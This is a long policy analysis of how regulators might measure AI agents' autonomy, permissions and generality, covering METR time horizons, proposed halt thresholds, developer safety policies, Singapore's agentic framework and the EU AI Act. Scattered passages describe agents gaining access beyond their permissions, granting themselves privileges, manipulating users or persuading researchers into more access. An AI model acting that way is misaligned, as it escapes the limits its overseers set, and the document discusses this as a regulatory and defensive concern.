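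Even within software, the test tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with full instructions and clear criteria for success. METR also times people who don't know the project beforehand, and compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an experienced employee would often be faster. METR's *Notes* also describes a study of code by recent agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. The software projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

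Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that these differences make the horizon badly misleading. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using data that companies have published about their own research tasks. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. His OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear or impossible requests, so it depends partly on his judgment.

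OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides enough data for a rough check. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. Placing each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives the following horizons:

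| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

This is crude, especially for the 80 per cent column, where the values are well below the length of the shortest tasks used. But it supports Naam's view that agents perform far worse on real work than on the benchmark, and that their 80 per cent horizon on real work has grown slowly. It also suggests that the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, and so that agents improved quickly at OpenAI's own work. Success varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that runs finished models.

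METR's November update tried to include work that calls for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests are closer to a senior researcher's work, but they would be harder to defend in court because the results depend on the opinion of METR's employees.

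### The proposal to halt at two months

One proposal would set a red line requiring developers to halt when an independent body measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon at more than two months. Its author chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The author admits that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks it matters more to make a concrete commitment in advance.

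"Two months" could mean about 334 hours of full-time work or the roughly 1,440 hours in two calendar months. METR counts the time people spend on a task, so 334 hours is the natural reading. A 16-hour horizon would have to double 4.4 times to reach 334 hours and 6.5 times to reach 1,440 hours. The table gives the resulting dates from two starting points. The second is GPT-6 Astra's release, with the reported working week taken as 40 hours.

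| Starting point | Doubling time | 334 hours | 1,440 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in May 2026 | 4 months | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months | August 2027 | March 2028 |

The proposal assumes a doubling time of about 3.5 months and is meant to leave roughly two years for preparation. These figures fit the calendar reading better. A company close to the limit would argue for that reading because it would gain seven to nine months.

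Measuring a 334-hour horizon would also be slow and expensive. An evaluator would have to pay professionals to do tasks both shorter and longer than that. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 334-hour task would cost about $50,000, and three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $4.5 million. Each attempt would take two months, during which the best models' horizon would grow by about 40 per cent if it doubled every four months. The evaluator would therefore have to prepare the tasks long before any model came near the threshold. It could use experts' estimates of how long the tasks take instead, but those would be easier to challenge.

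The comparison with a conference paper is also imperfect, because reviewers judge whether a paper is original and worth publishing, while software scores most of METR's tasks. A model could pass the two-month threshold by finishing very long programming projects and still have no good research ideas. Someone who fears that AI will speed up its own development may accept that false positive, since much of AI research is programming, but a developer forced to stop would be less willing to accept it.

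METR has also tested a measure that doesn't need months-long tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. On a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. This measure shows how much a model improved something, not only whether it passed. But cutting a model's price would raise its expenditure horizon even if its abilities stayed the same.

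### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own thresholds

The two-month proposal began as a criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement is indicated by either an AI that performs as a superhuman research scientist or new generations of models arriving five times as fast for several months.

The critic argues that both come too late. Six months at five times the normal speed would already amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress. The critic also objects that the framework doesn't define a generational improvement, specify how many months "several" means, or include a test for a superhuman researcher. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. These are strong objections to using the threshold as law, because OpenAI and a regulator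 could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

Anthropic's criterion is stricter and somewhat clearer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. A developer meets it when its models' overall capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by that point to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development, but it has not promised to halt there.

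This criterion has already produced the kind of dispute that a legal threshold would. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it "plausible" that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

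In its wider investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate is below Anthropic's threshold of two, but more than half of the interval is above it. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The choice of baseline could also determine whether the threshold is met. METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's criterion refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which might be higher.

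The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Anthropic's word "plausibly" makes the second condition fairly easy to meet despite this disagreement, but a court would need to know what degree of plausibility is required.

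The three thresholds would take effect at very different times. Anthropic may have passed its own in 2026. A model would probably reach the two-month horizon in 2027 or 2028 if the trend holds, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is still far below OpenAI's factor of five. An outsider with access to a model can measure its time horizon, but can barely measure a company's acceleration without the company's internal records.

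### The independent evaluator

The two-month proposal depends on an independent body, and METR is the obvious candidate for now. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free usage. A company that expected METR's result to trigger a ban might stop cooperating, so the law would have to require companies to provide access.

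METR also has limited capacity, since a time horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't promise to cover every important model. By August 2026 it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public, but Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the company had released. Those are the models most likely to be speeding up Anthropic's research, and a threshold that relied on METR's published chart would miss them.

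METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) asks the US government to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the creation of formal standards for how and when developers measure long-horizon autonomy and automated AI research. A law could then refer to a public standard, with set procedures for changing the tasks, instead of one nonprofit's website. Several evaluators could also apply the same standard, which would show how far their results differ.

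A standard would not solve the problem of secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others accelerate. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality. A regulator entitled to read the private risk report would have known in August that Anthropic thought it might already have passed a factor of two.

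## Permissions and access to resources as measures of autonomy

Evaluators need weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and they need a company's confidential records to measure how fast its research is accelerating. They could find out what an agent has access to much sooner, because someone has to set up its accounts and tools before it can work. An agent's access also shows whether it could move money or delete files, which its time horizon doesn't show.

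*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) calls such access "affordances", meaning the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system. The table lists eight items that an inspector could check, with an illustrative grade for each.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Sees only what a user supplies | Can read them | Can change them |
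| Credentials | None | An account with fixed rights | Can create accounts or change rights |
| Money | None | Can spend up to a limit | No limit |
| Internet | None | Listed sites | Any site |
| Compute | Small fixed amount | Large fixed amount | Can rent more |
| Memory | Cleared after each task | Kept for one project | Kept indefinitely |
| Other agents | Can't start any | Can start a fixed number | No fixed number |
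| Reversibility | Every action is easy to undo | Some are costly to undo | Some are impossible to undo |

The details of an entry can matter more than its grade. For example, an agent that may pay up to £500 at a time and makes 300 payments a day can spend up to £150,000 a day.

### What affordances add to capability

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to gain new ones. For example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator.

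A permission list describes only a system's affordances. It stays the same when a company installs a better model, although the agent may then do much more with the same access. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want the amount of auditing to increase with both capabilities and affordances. They suggest that a very capable system that could communicate only with researchers, through a terminal, might persuade those researchers to connect it to the internet. A short permission list is weaker evidence of safety for a stronger model, and evaluators need separate tests to find out what the model could do with more access.

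Their main recommendation is that developers undergo an audit before they expand a system's affordances. An expansion can be a new tool, a new scaffold, a release to more users or the removal of a guardrail, such as a rule that the agent must ask before spending money. Under this recommendation, a company that adjusts its agents every week would face constant audits, so a law would need to specify which changes are too small to require one.

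### Scoring an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score agents without running them. They examined applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making AI agents. Their method rates two attributes of impact (the actions an agent can take and the environment it works in) and three of oversight (how its steps are organised, when it consults a human and what people can see of its work). Each attribute has three levels.

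Three researchers scored ten applications by searching their source code for certain settings. One setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a Docker container, a closed-off environment that stops the code from directly changing the computer it runs on. Another controls whether the agent asks for human input always, never, or only about when to stop.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at highest | Agreement (kappa) |
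|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and compute | Internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults a user | Never consults a user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was lowest, at 0.30, for actions, the attribute closest to a permission list. One reason is that developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do. Kappa also falls when most cases get the same score, so the raters may have agreed about actions more often than the low kappa suggests.

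The settings for human involvement can also be misleading. An agent set to ask for human input after every step may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. The applications Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama each have one sub-agent that needs a human and others that never consult one, but the researchers gave Dream Team the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest.

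Code inspection is cheap. Nobody runs the agent, so it can't do any harm during the test, but the inspector also won't see behaviour that emerges only in use. These ten applications were open source, but a regulator would need a legal right to see the code of commercial products. Cihon and colleagues found that developers readily adopted AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so better defaults in one popular framework could improve many products.

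### A read-only monitor and a supervised agent

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) places agents on a grid of autonomy and agency. The autonomy axis adapts Feng's five user roles, and the agency axis covers what the agent can perceive and affect. At agency level 1, an agent works only with the text it receives. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read external sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as making a payment.

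An "Autonomous Monitor" in this scheme has high autonomy but can only read external sources. It might scan new legislation all day and post summaries to an internal dashboard. A "Supertool" has low autonomy and high agency. It might update official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. Under most of the definitions based on supervision, the monitor would count as autonomous but the supertool would not.

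The monitor could easily be safer than the supertool. Suppose each agent performs 100 tasks a day and gets two wrong, and the supertool's supervisor catches 80 per cent of its errors. About two wrong notices will still go out every five working days, and withdrawing each one may require a formal procedure. The monitor will produce ten bad summaries in that time and nobody will check them, but none of them changes an official record, and a reader who doubts one can look up the law.

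The comparison depends on what people do with the summaries. If a company changed its contracts based on an unchecked summary, a mistake by the monitor could be expensive. Safin and Balta consider both designs viable and don't estimate the risk of either. Their grid includes curves that join equally suitable designs, but these are sketches that nobody has yet tested on real deployments.

The grid is still useful to a regulator because it separates approval from reversibility. A manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover, so adding an approval step should lower an agent's autonomy rating but not its agency rating. To lower the agency rating, a company could have the agent save its changes as drafts that take effect only after a separate step. It could also build the tool to reject forbidden requests, whatever the model produces.

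Safin and Balta add that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another, so a permission test has to cover each deployment.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), turns these distinctions into advice for companies. IMDA launched the framework in January and updated it in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

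IMDA treats an agent's autonomy as separate from its "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions. In its list of risk factors, autonomy affects how likely a mistake is, while the scope and reversibility of actions affect how bad it would be.

IMDA's main recommendation on permissions is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Permissions should generally expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. A user should not be able to give an agent more access than the user has. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and the company should keep a central register of agents and their permissions. IMDA also prefers technical limits to written instructions, so a company should block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

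IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, but companies may disagree about which actions those are. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that emails documents to the responsible department, and they classify those emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can catch mistakes. Both views are reasonable, because a colleague can return a misdirected document, but disclosing a confidential one to a customer can't be undone. A law would therefore have to classify emails by recipient and content.

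A case study in the framework shows a similar problem. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is feasible. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60 per cent of requests, without an engineer. For the next 30 per cent, an engineer must approve any action, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent. The lowest tier includes "access requests" and the highest includes "permission modifications", yet granting someone access to a database could be either. Dayos treats the lowest tier as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't recover data that someone has already copied.

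IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that serve several people or start other agents. Suppose one agent serves a payroll clerk and a receptionist. If it has the clerk's permissions, the receptionist may be able to get salary data from it, but if it has only the permissions they share, it can't help the clerk with payroll.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including the actions each can take, when it needs approval and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The index excludes agents without write access to a computer, such as read-only monitors.

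The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56 per cent). According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where a request came from. IMDA's advice about verifiable identities was therefore well ahead of common practice at the end of 2025, when the researchers stopped collecting data.

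These figures measure disclosure, so a developer that published nothing may still have tested its agent carefully. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and did not test the agents' behaviour. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. A regulator with the power to demand answers could obtain much of the missing information. But for business platforms, it would also have to ask the customers, who build their own agents and choose much of what those agents can access. These agents were at autonomy level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing them, but at levels 3 to 5 in use.

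### Scoring two deployments of one model

Suppose a furniture retailer uses the same model in two agents. The research agent reads sales records and any public website, remembers past projects and can start up to ten sub-agents, but it can't submit forms or change records. The refund agent has no internet access. It can edit customer records, permanently delete accounts and issue refunds of up to £500. The grades come from the earlier table.

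| Item | Research agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Money | 0 | 1 |
| Internet | 2 | 0 |
| Compute | 1 | 0 |
| Memory | 2 | 0 |
| Other agents | 1 | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 2 |
| Total, equal weights | 8 | 6 |
| Total, triple weight for records, money and reversibility | 10 | 16 |

With equal weights, the research agent scores higher, but the refund agent overtakes it once records, money and reversibility each count more than 1.5 times as much as the other items. The right weights depend on whether the regulator is more worried about lost money and records or about an agent that can gather information and multiply, which cannot be determined from the permission lists. A company whose agent scored just above a legal threshold would therefore have good grounds to challenge the weights.

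Ranking two agents by their total grades is reliable only when one scores at least as high as the other on every item. Adding up grades also ignores the risks of combining permissions. For example, an agent with access to either confidential sales records or the internet alone is fairly safe, but an agent with both could leak the records.

A regulator could attach duties to particular permissions instead of assigning weights to them. A rule requiring human approval for every irreversible action would cover the refund agent's deletions, and the retailer could not escape it by removing the agent's memory or reducing its computing power. The regulator would still have to choose which permissions carry duties, but a court could apply such a rule without deciding how much internet access should count relative to the ability to issue refunds.

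### Granted and effective access

Permissions are among the easiest properties of an agent to audit. An inspector can export the list of accounts and rights, compare it with the company's register and try a few forbidden actions to see whether the system blocks them. Two inspectors should mostly agree on which permissions are listed, but the low agreement on actions in Cihon's study suggests they might disagree about what those permissions let the agent do.

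The list shows the access a company has granted, but an agent's effective access, meaning everything it can reach, may be wider. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), on preparing for AI that people can no longer control, gives the example of an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and so could give itself more resources or privileges. The playbook also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

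An agent could also gain access through other software. Suppose a company's research agent has no right to read payroll data but can file IT requests, and a second agent approves routine requests automatically. The research agent may be able to get the data by requesting it, even though neither agent's permission list gives it access to payroll. In Sharkey's terms, payroll data would be outside the research agent's contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones.

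This is more than a theoretical concern, since in 2026 AI agents from more than one developer reached real systems outside their authorised scope.

The difference between granted and effective access can change a score. The retailer's research agent got 0 for reversibility because it can't change any records. But the search terms it sends to outside websites could contain confidential sales figures, and nobody can undo a leak. If an inspector raised the reversibility grade to 2, the agent's weighted total would rise from 10 to 16, the same as the refund agent's.

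An agent's effective access can also be narrower than its list of permissions suggests. Its account may have permission to write to a database, but the agent may have to use a tool that accepts only drafts. An inspector who looked only at the account's permissions would overstate what the agent could do.

A regulator could require companies to test effective access in a copy of the deployment, with fake data and no connection to real systems. Testers would instruct the agent to reach things outside its permission list and would record what it reached. The test can show that a restriction fails but not that it will always hold, because a more capable model might find a route that the tested one missed. The company would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it upgraded the model, even if the permission list stayed the same.

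## How EU law decides that a model is general-purpose

A law aimed at systems that are both autonomous and general needs a test for generality, and the EU AI Act already contains one. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and it doesn't mention autonomy.

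The consequences of meeting the definition are much milder than in Aguirre's scheme. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model wrongly falls under the definition has extra paperwork but can still sell the model.

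### The compute criterion

"Significant" and "wide" have no numerical thresholds. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it can't feasibly list every capability and task that would qualify, so it offers an "indicative criterion" instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language (as speech or text, including computer code) or turn text into images or video.

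The compute figure derives from recital 98 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data. Training compute is approximately 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. If its developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which is still a lot of data, the model could satisfy the recital but would use only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, too little to meet the compute criterion.

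The consultation draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, which would have covered this model. The European Commission raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that its examples below that level, which academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research, didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The draft also treated the criterion as a rebuttable presumption, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, whereas the final version treats it only as indicative.

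The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. It accepts that image and video generators have a narrower range of uses but considers their output flexible enough to count as general-purpose. Aguirre's definition uses similar words, but he classes image generators as not general. He also classes MuZero as general because it learned several games, while the Commission gives a model trained for chess or video games as an example of a narrow one.

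### Large models that remain narrow

A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and one that doesn't meet it is still general-purpose if it can perform such a range competently. The guidelines include eight examples of specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| Purpose of the model | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? |
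|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes |
| Reading text aloud | Yes |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes |
| Filling in damaged parts of images | Yes |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech |
| Generating sound effects | Yes, although any speech it produces is poor |
| Playing chess or video games | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No |

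The Commission would treat all eight as narrow, provided they can do only the job in the table. Using the criterion alone would classify two of them correctly. The Commission picked these cases to illustrate the exceptions, so they don't give an error rate, but they do show that output type is a weak filter for speech and audio models.

The two image-editing examples are also confusing, because the guidelines state that these models meet the criterion by being able to generate images, but the criterion refers to turning text into images. An upscaler starts from an image, so it arguably doesn't meet the criterion.

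The proviso is a bigger problem, because the examples don't settle how to count tasks. Suppose a company's speech model transcribes ninety languages, translates them and summarises phone calls. The company could call this one task, processing speech, while the Commission could call it three distinct tasks. An earlier Q&A from the European Commission adds that a model may be general within a single flexible medium, and even if its developer tuned it for one task, so the company can't rely on the model's stated purpose.

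None of the examples shows the opposite exception, a small model that is nevertheless general. A developer could make one by distilling a larger model, and it would not meet the criterion if only its own training compute counted. A robot model that could cook, clean and repair furniture but produced only movements would also not meet the criterion, however much compute went into it. Both models might well satisfy Article 3(63), but the Commission would have to argue this from the definition because it could not rely on the criterion.

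The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". It defends the measure mainly on the grounds that providers can easily estimate it, though outsiders find this harder. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future, but its publication page still offered the July 2025 guidelines in May 2026.

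### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a second tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July, but the updated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows no change to this presumption.

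The first tier concerns how many kinds of task a model can do, and the second concerns how it compares with the best models available. The second figure is a hundred times the first, but that doesn't mean a hundred times as much generality. A model must be general-purpose to enter the second tier, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to meet that definition. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that could only design viruses would fall outside both tiers, although other parts of the Act or other laws might cover it.

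Providers must estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. They may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. They bear the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

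A company could plausibly argue that its model poses no systemic risk if the model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and trails the leaders on most benchmarks. It could not plausibly argue this for a leading model just because the model refuses dangerous requests, since the Commission treats refusals and other safeguards as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission is deciding. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

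The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the types of input and output. The others include benchmark results, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

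Annex XIII is therefore the part of these rules closest to Aguirre's combination of properties. It is also the least precise, because it gives the criteria no weights and almost no cutoffs. A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new and objective reasons. A complaint that the Commission weighed the original evidence badly would not be enough, so the provider would have to take it to court.

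### Measuring generality with tests

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked a pool of 15 outside experts for better methods and published six studies in 2025. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is one of them and concerns the second tier. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another, which would use a model's number of users as an indicator of systemic risk.

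In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, the study on the first tier, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose testing abilities instead of counting tasks. From a list of 14 cognitive abilities inspired by research on human intelligence, they pick four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They admit that a different selection could be defensible.

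The evaluator first excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, which would exclude a weather model. The remaining models answer questions from a collection of over 16,000, drawn from existing benchmarks. A language model has already used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question demands. To score a model's reasoning at level 3, the evaluator discards questions that demand more than level 3 of any other ability, so that trouble with difficult prose, for example, isn't mistaken for weak reasoning. A model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's 50 per cent time horizon.

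The evaluator then combines the four scores. Suppose a model scores 6 on three abilities and 1 on the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 4.75, its geometric mean 3.83 and its harmonic mean 2.67. With a cutoff of 4, the model counts as general-purpose by the arithmetic mean but not by the other two. It would also qualify under a rule that required a pass on three of the four abilities, an option that Burden and colleagues suggest. For the 15 language models they examined, the choice of mean made little difference, because most scored fairly evenly across the four abilities.

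The cutoff mattered far more. On the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose with a cutoff of 3.5, four with 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 with 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to the authorities but say that 4.0 matches intuition, and they mention GPT-4o as a model it would include. However, GPT-4o's mean in their table is 3.90, which is below that cutoff.

Meta reports using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones. It scored 3.73, so a cutoff of 4.0 would exclude it from the general-purpose category and therefore from the systemic-risk tier. A much smaller model distilled by DeepSeek would still qualify as general-purpose, with a score of 4.13. A regulator could avoid this result by choosing a lower cutoff, but would need a reason for the number it chose.

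Burden and colleagues want to define the levels by the share of people who would answer correctly, which is about one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Nobody can recruit enough people to check the higher levels directly, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from easier questions or test experts. The results would also depend on who is tested, because a science question that stumps the public may be routine for graduates. Still, evaluators could use the method to recognise a small model with broad abilities, which they can't do with the compute criterion. The study represents its authors' opinion, not the Commission's position.

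### Contesting a finding of generality

Each provider decides for itself whether its model is general-purpose, and the notification and rebuttal procedure doesn't apply to this first tier. A dispute would probably begin when the Commission tried to enforce the duties, which it has been able to do with fines since August 2026. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

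The speech company could therefore concede that its model used 10²⁴ FLOP and generates text, and still win. Its best evidence would be poor results on tasks outside speech processing, such as answering questions, writing code or planning a journey. The Commission could respond by choosing tasks on which the model did well. The Commission would probably have to prove that the model was general, because the final guidelines dropped the presumption. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, by contrast, the provider has to disprove high-impact capabilities.

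For most companies, keeping the documents will be cheaper than disputing whether a model is general-purpose. If the same definition triggered a ban, a company would have a strong reason to pay for tests and lawyers, and a court would have to decide how many tasks make a "wide range".

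## Measuring the breadth of tasks and transfer to new ones

A court has to decide what counts as one task before it can decide whether a model performs a "wide range" of tasks. The EU's compute criterion lets regulators postpone that question, but a direct test of generality requires an answer. Researchers have tried measuring how many areas of ability a system covers, how evenly it performs as problems get harder, and how well it learns new tasks.

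### The counting problem

Software that translates between 20 languages can be counted as doing one task, translation, or 380, one for each ordered pair of languages. Counting is harder for chat models because people can ask them for anything they can put into words, whereas a chess program accepts only chess moves. Summarising a contract, summarising it for a child and listing its risks could be three tasks or one. A regulator who wanted a high count could keep rewording requests.

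How test questions are grouped can also decide which of two systems looks more general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. When the questions are grouped into six tasks, one agent gets something right in every task and the other fails two tasks completely. But when the same questions are grouped into four subject areas, the first agent fails one area completely.

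*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation about a set of puzzle games for testing AI, uses a more objective rule. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If each game needs a 200-line program, a joint program of 200 lines would suggest they are too similar. A joint program of 250 lines would not, although the games would still have a lot in common. The rule works for small puzzles, but nobody can write a short program that summarises contracts, so it wouldn't settle most disputes about chat models.

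### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts abilities instead of tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human mental tests. The abilities are grouped into ten domains, each worth 10 points.

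| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
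| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple mental tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
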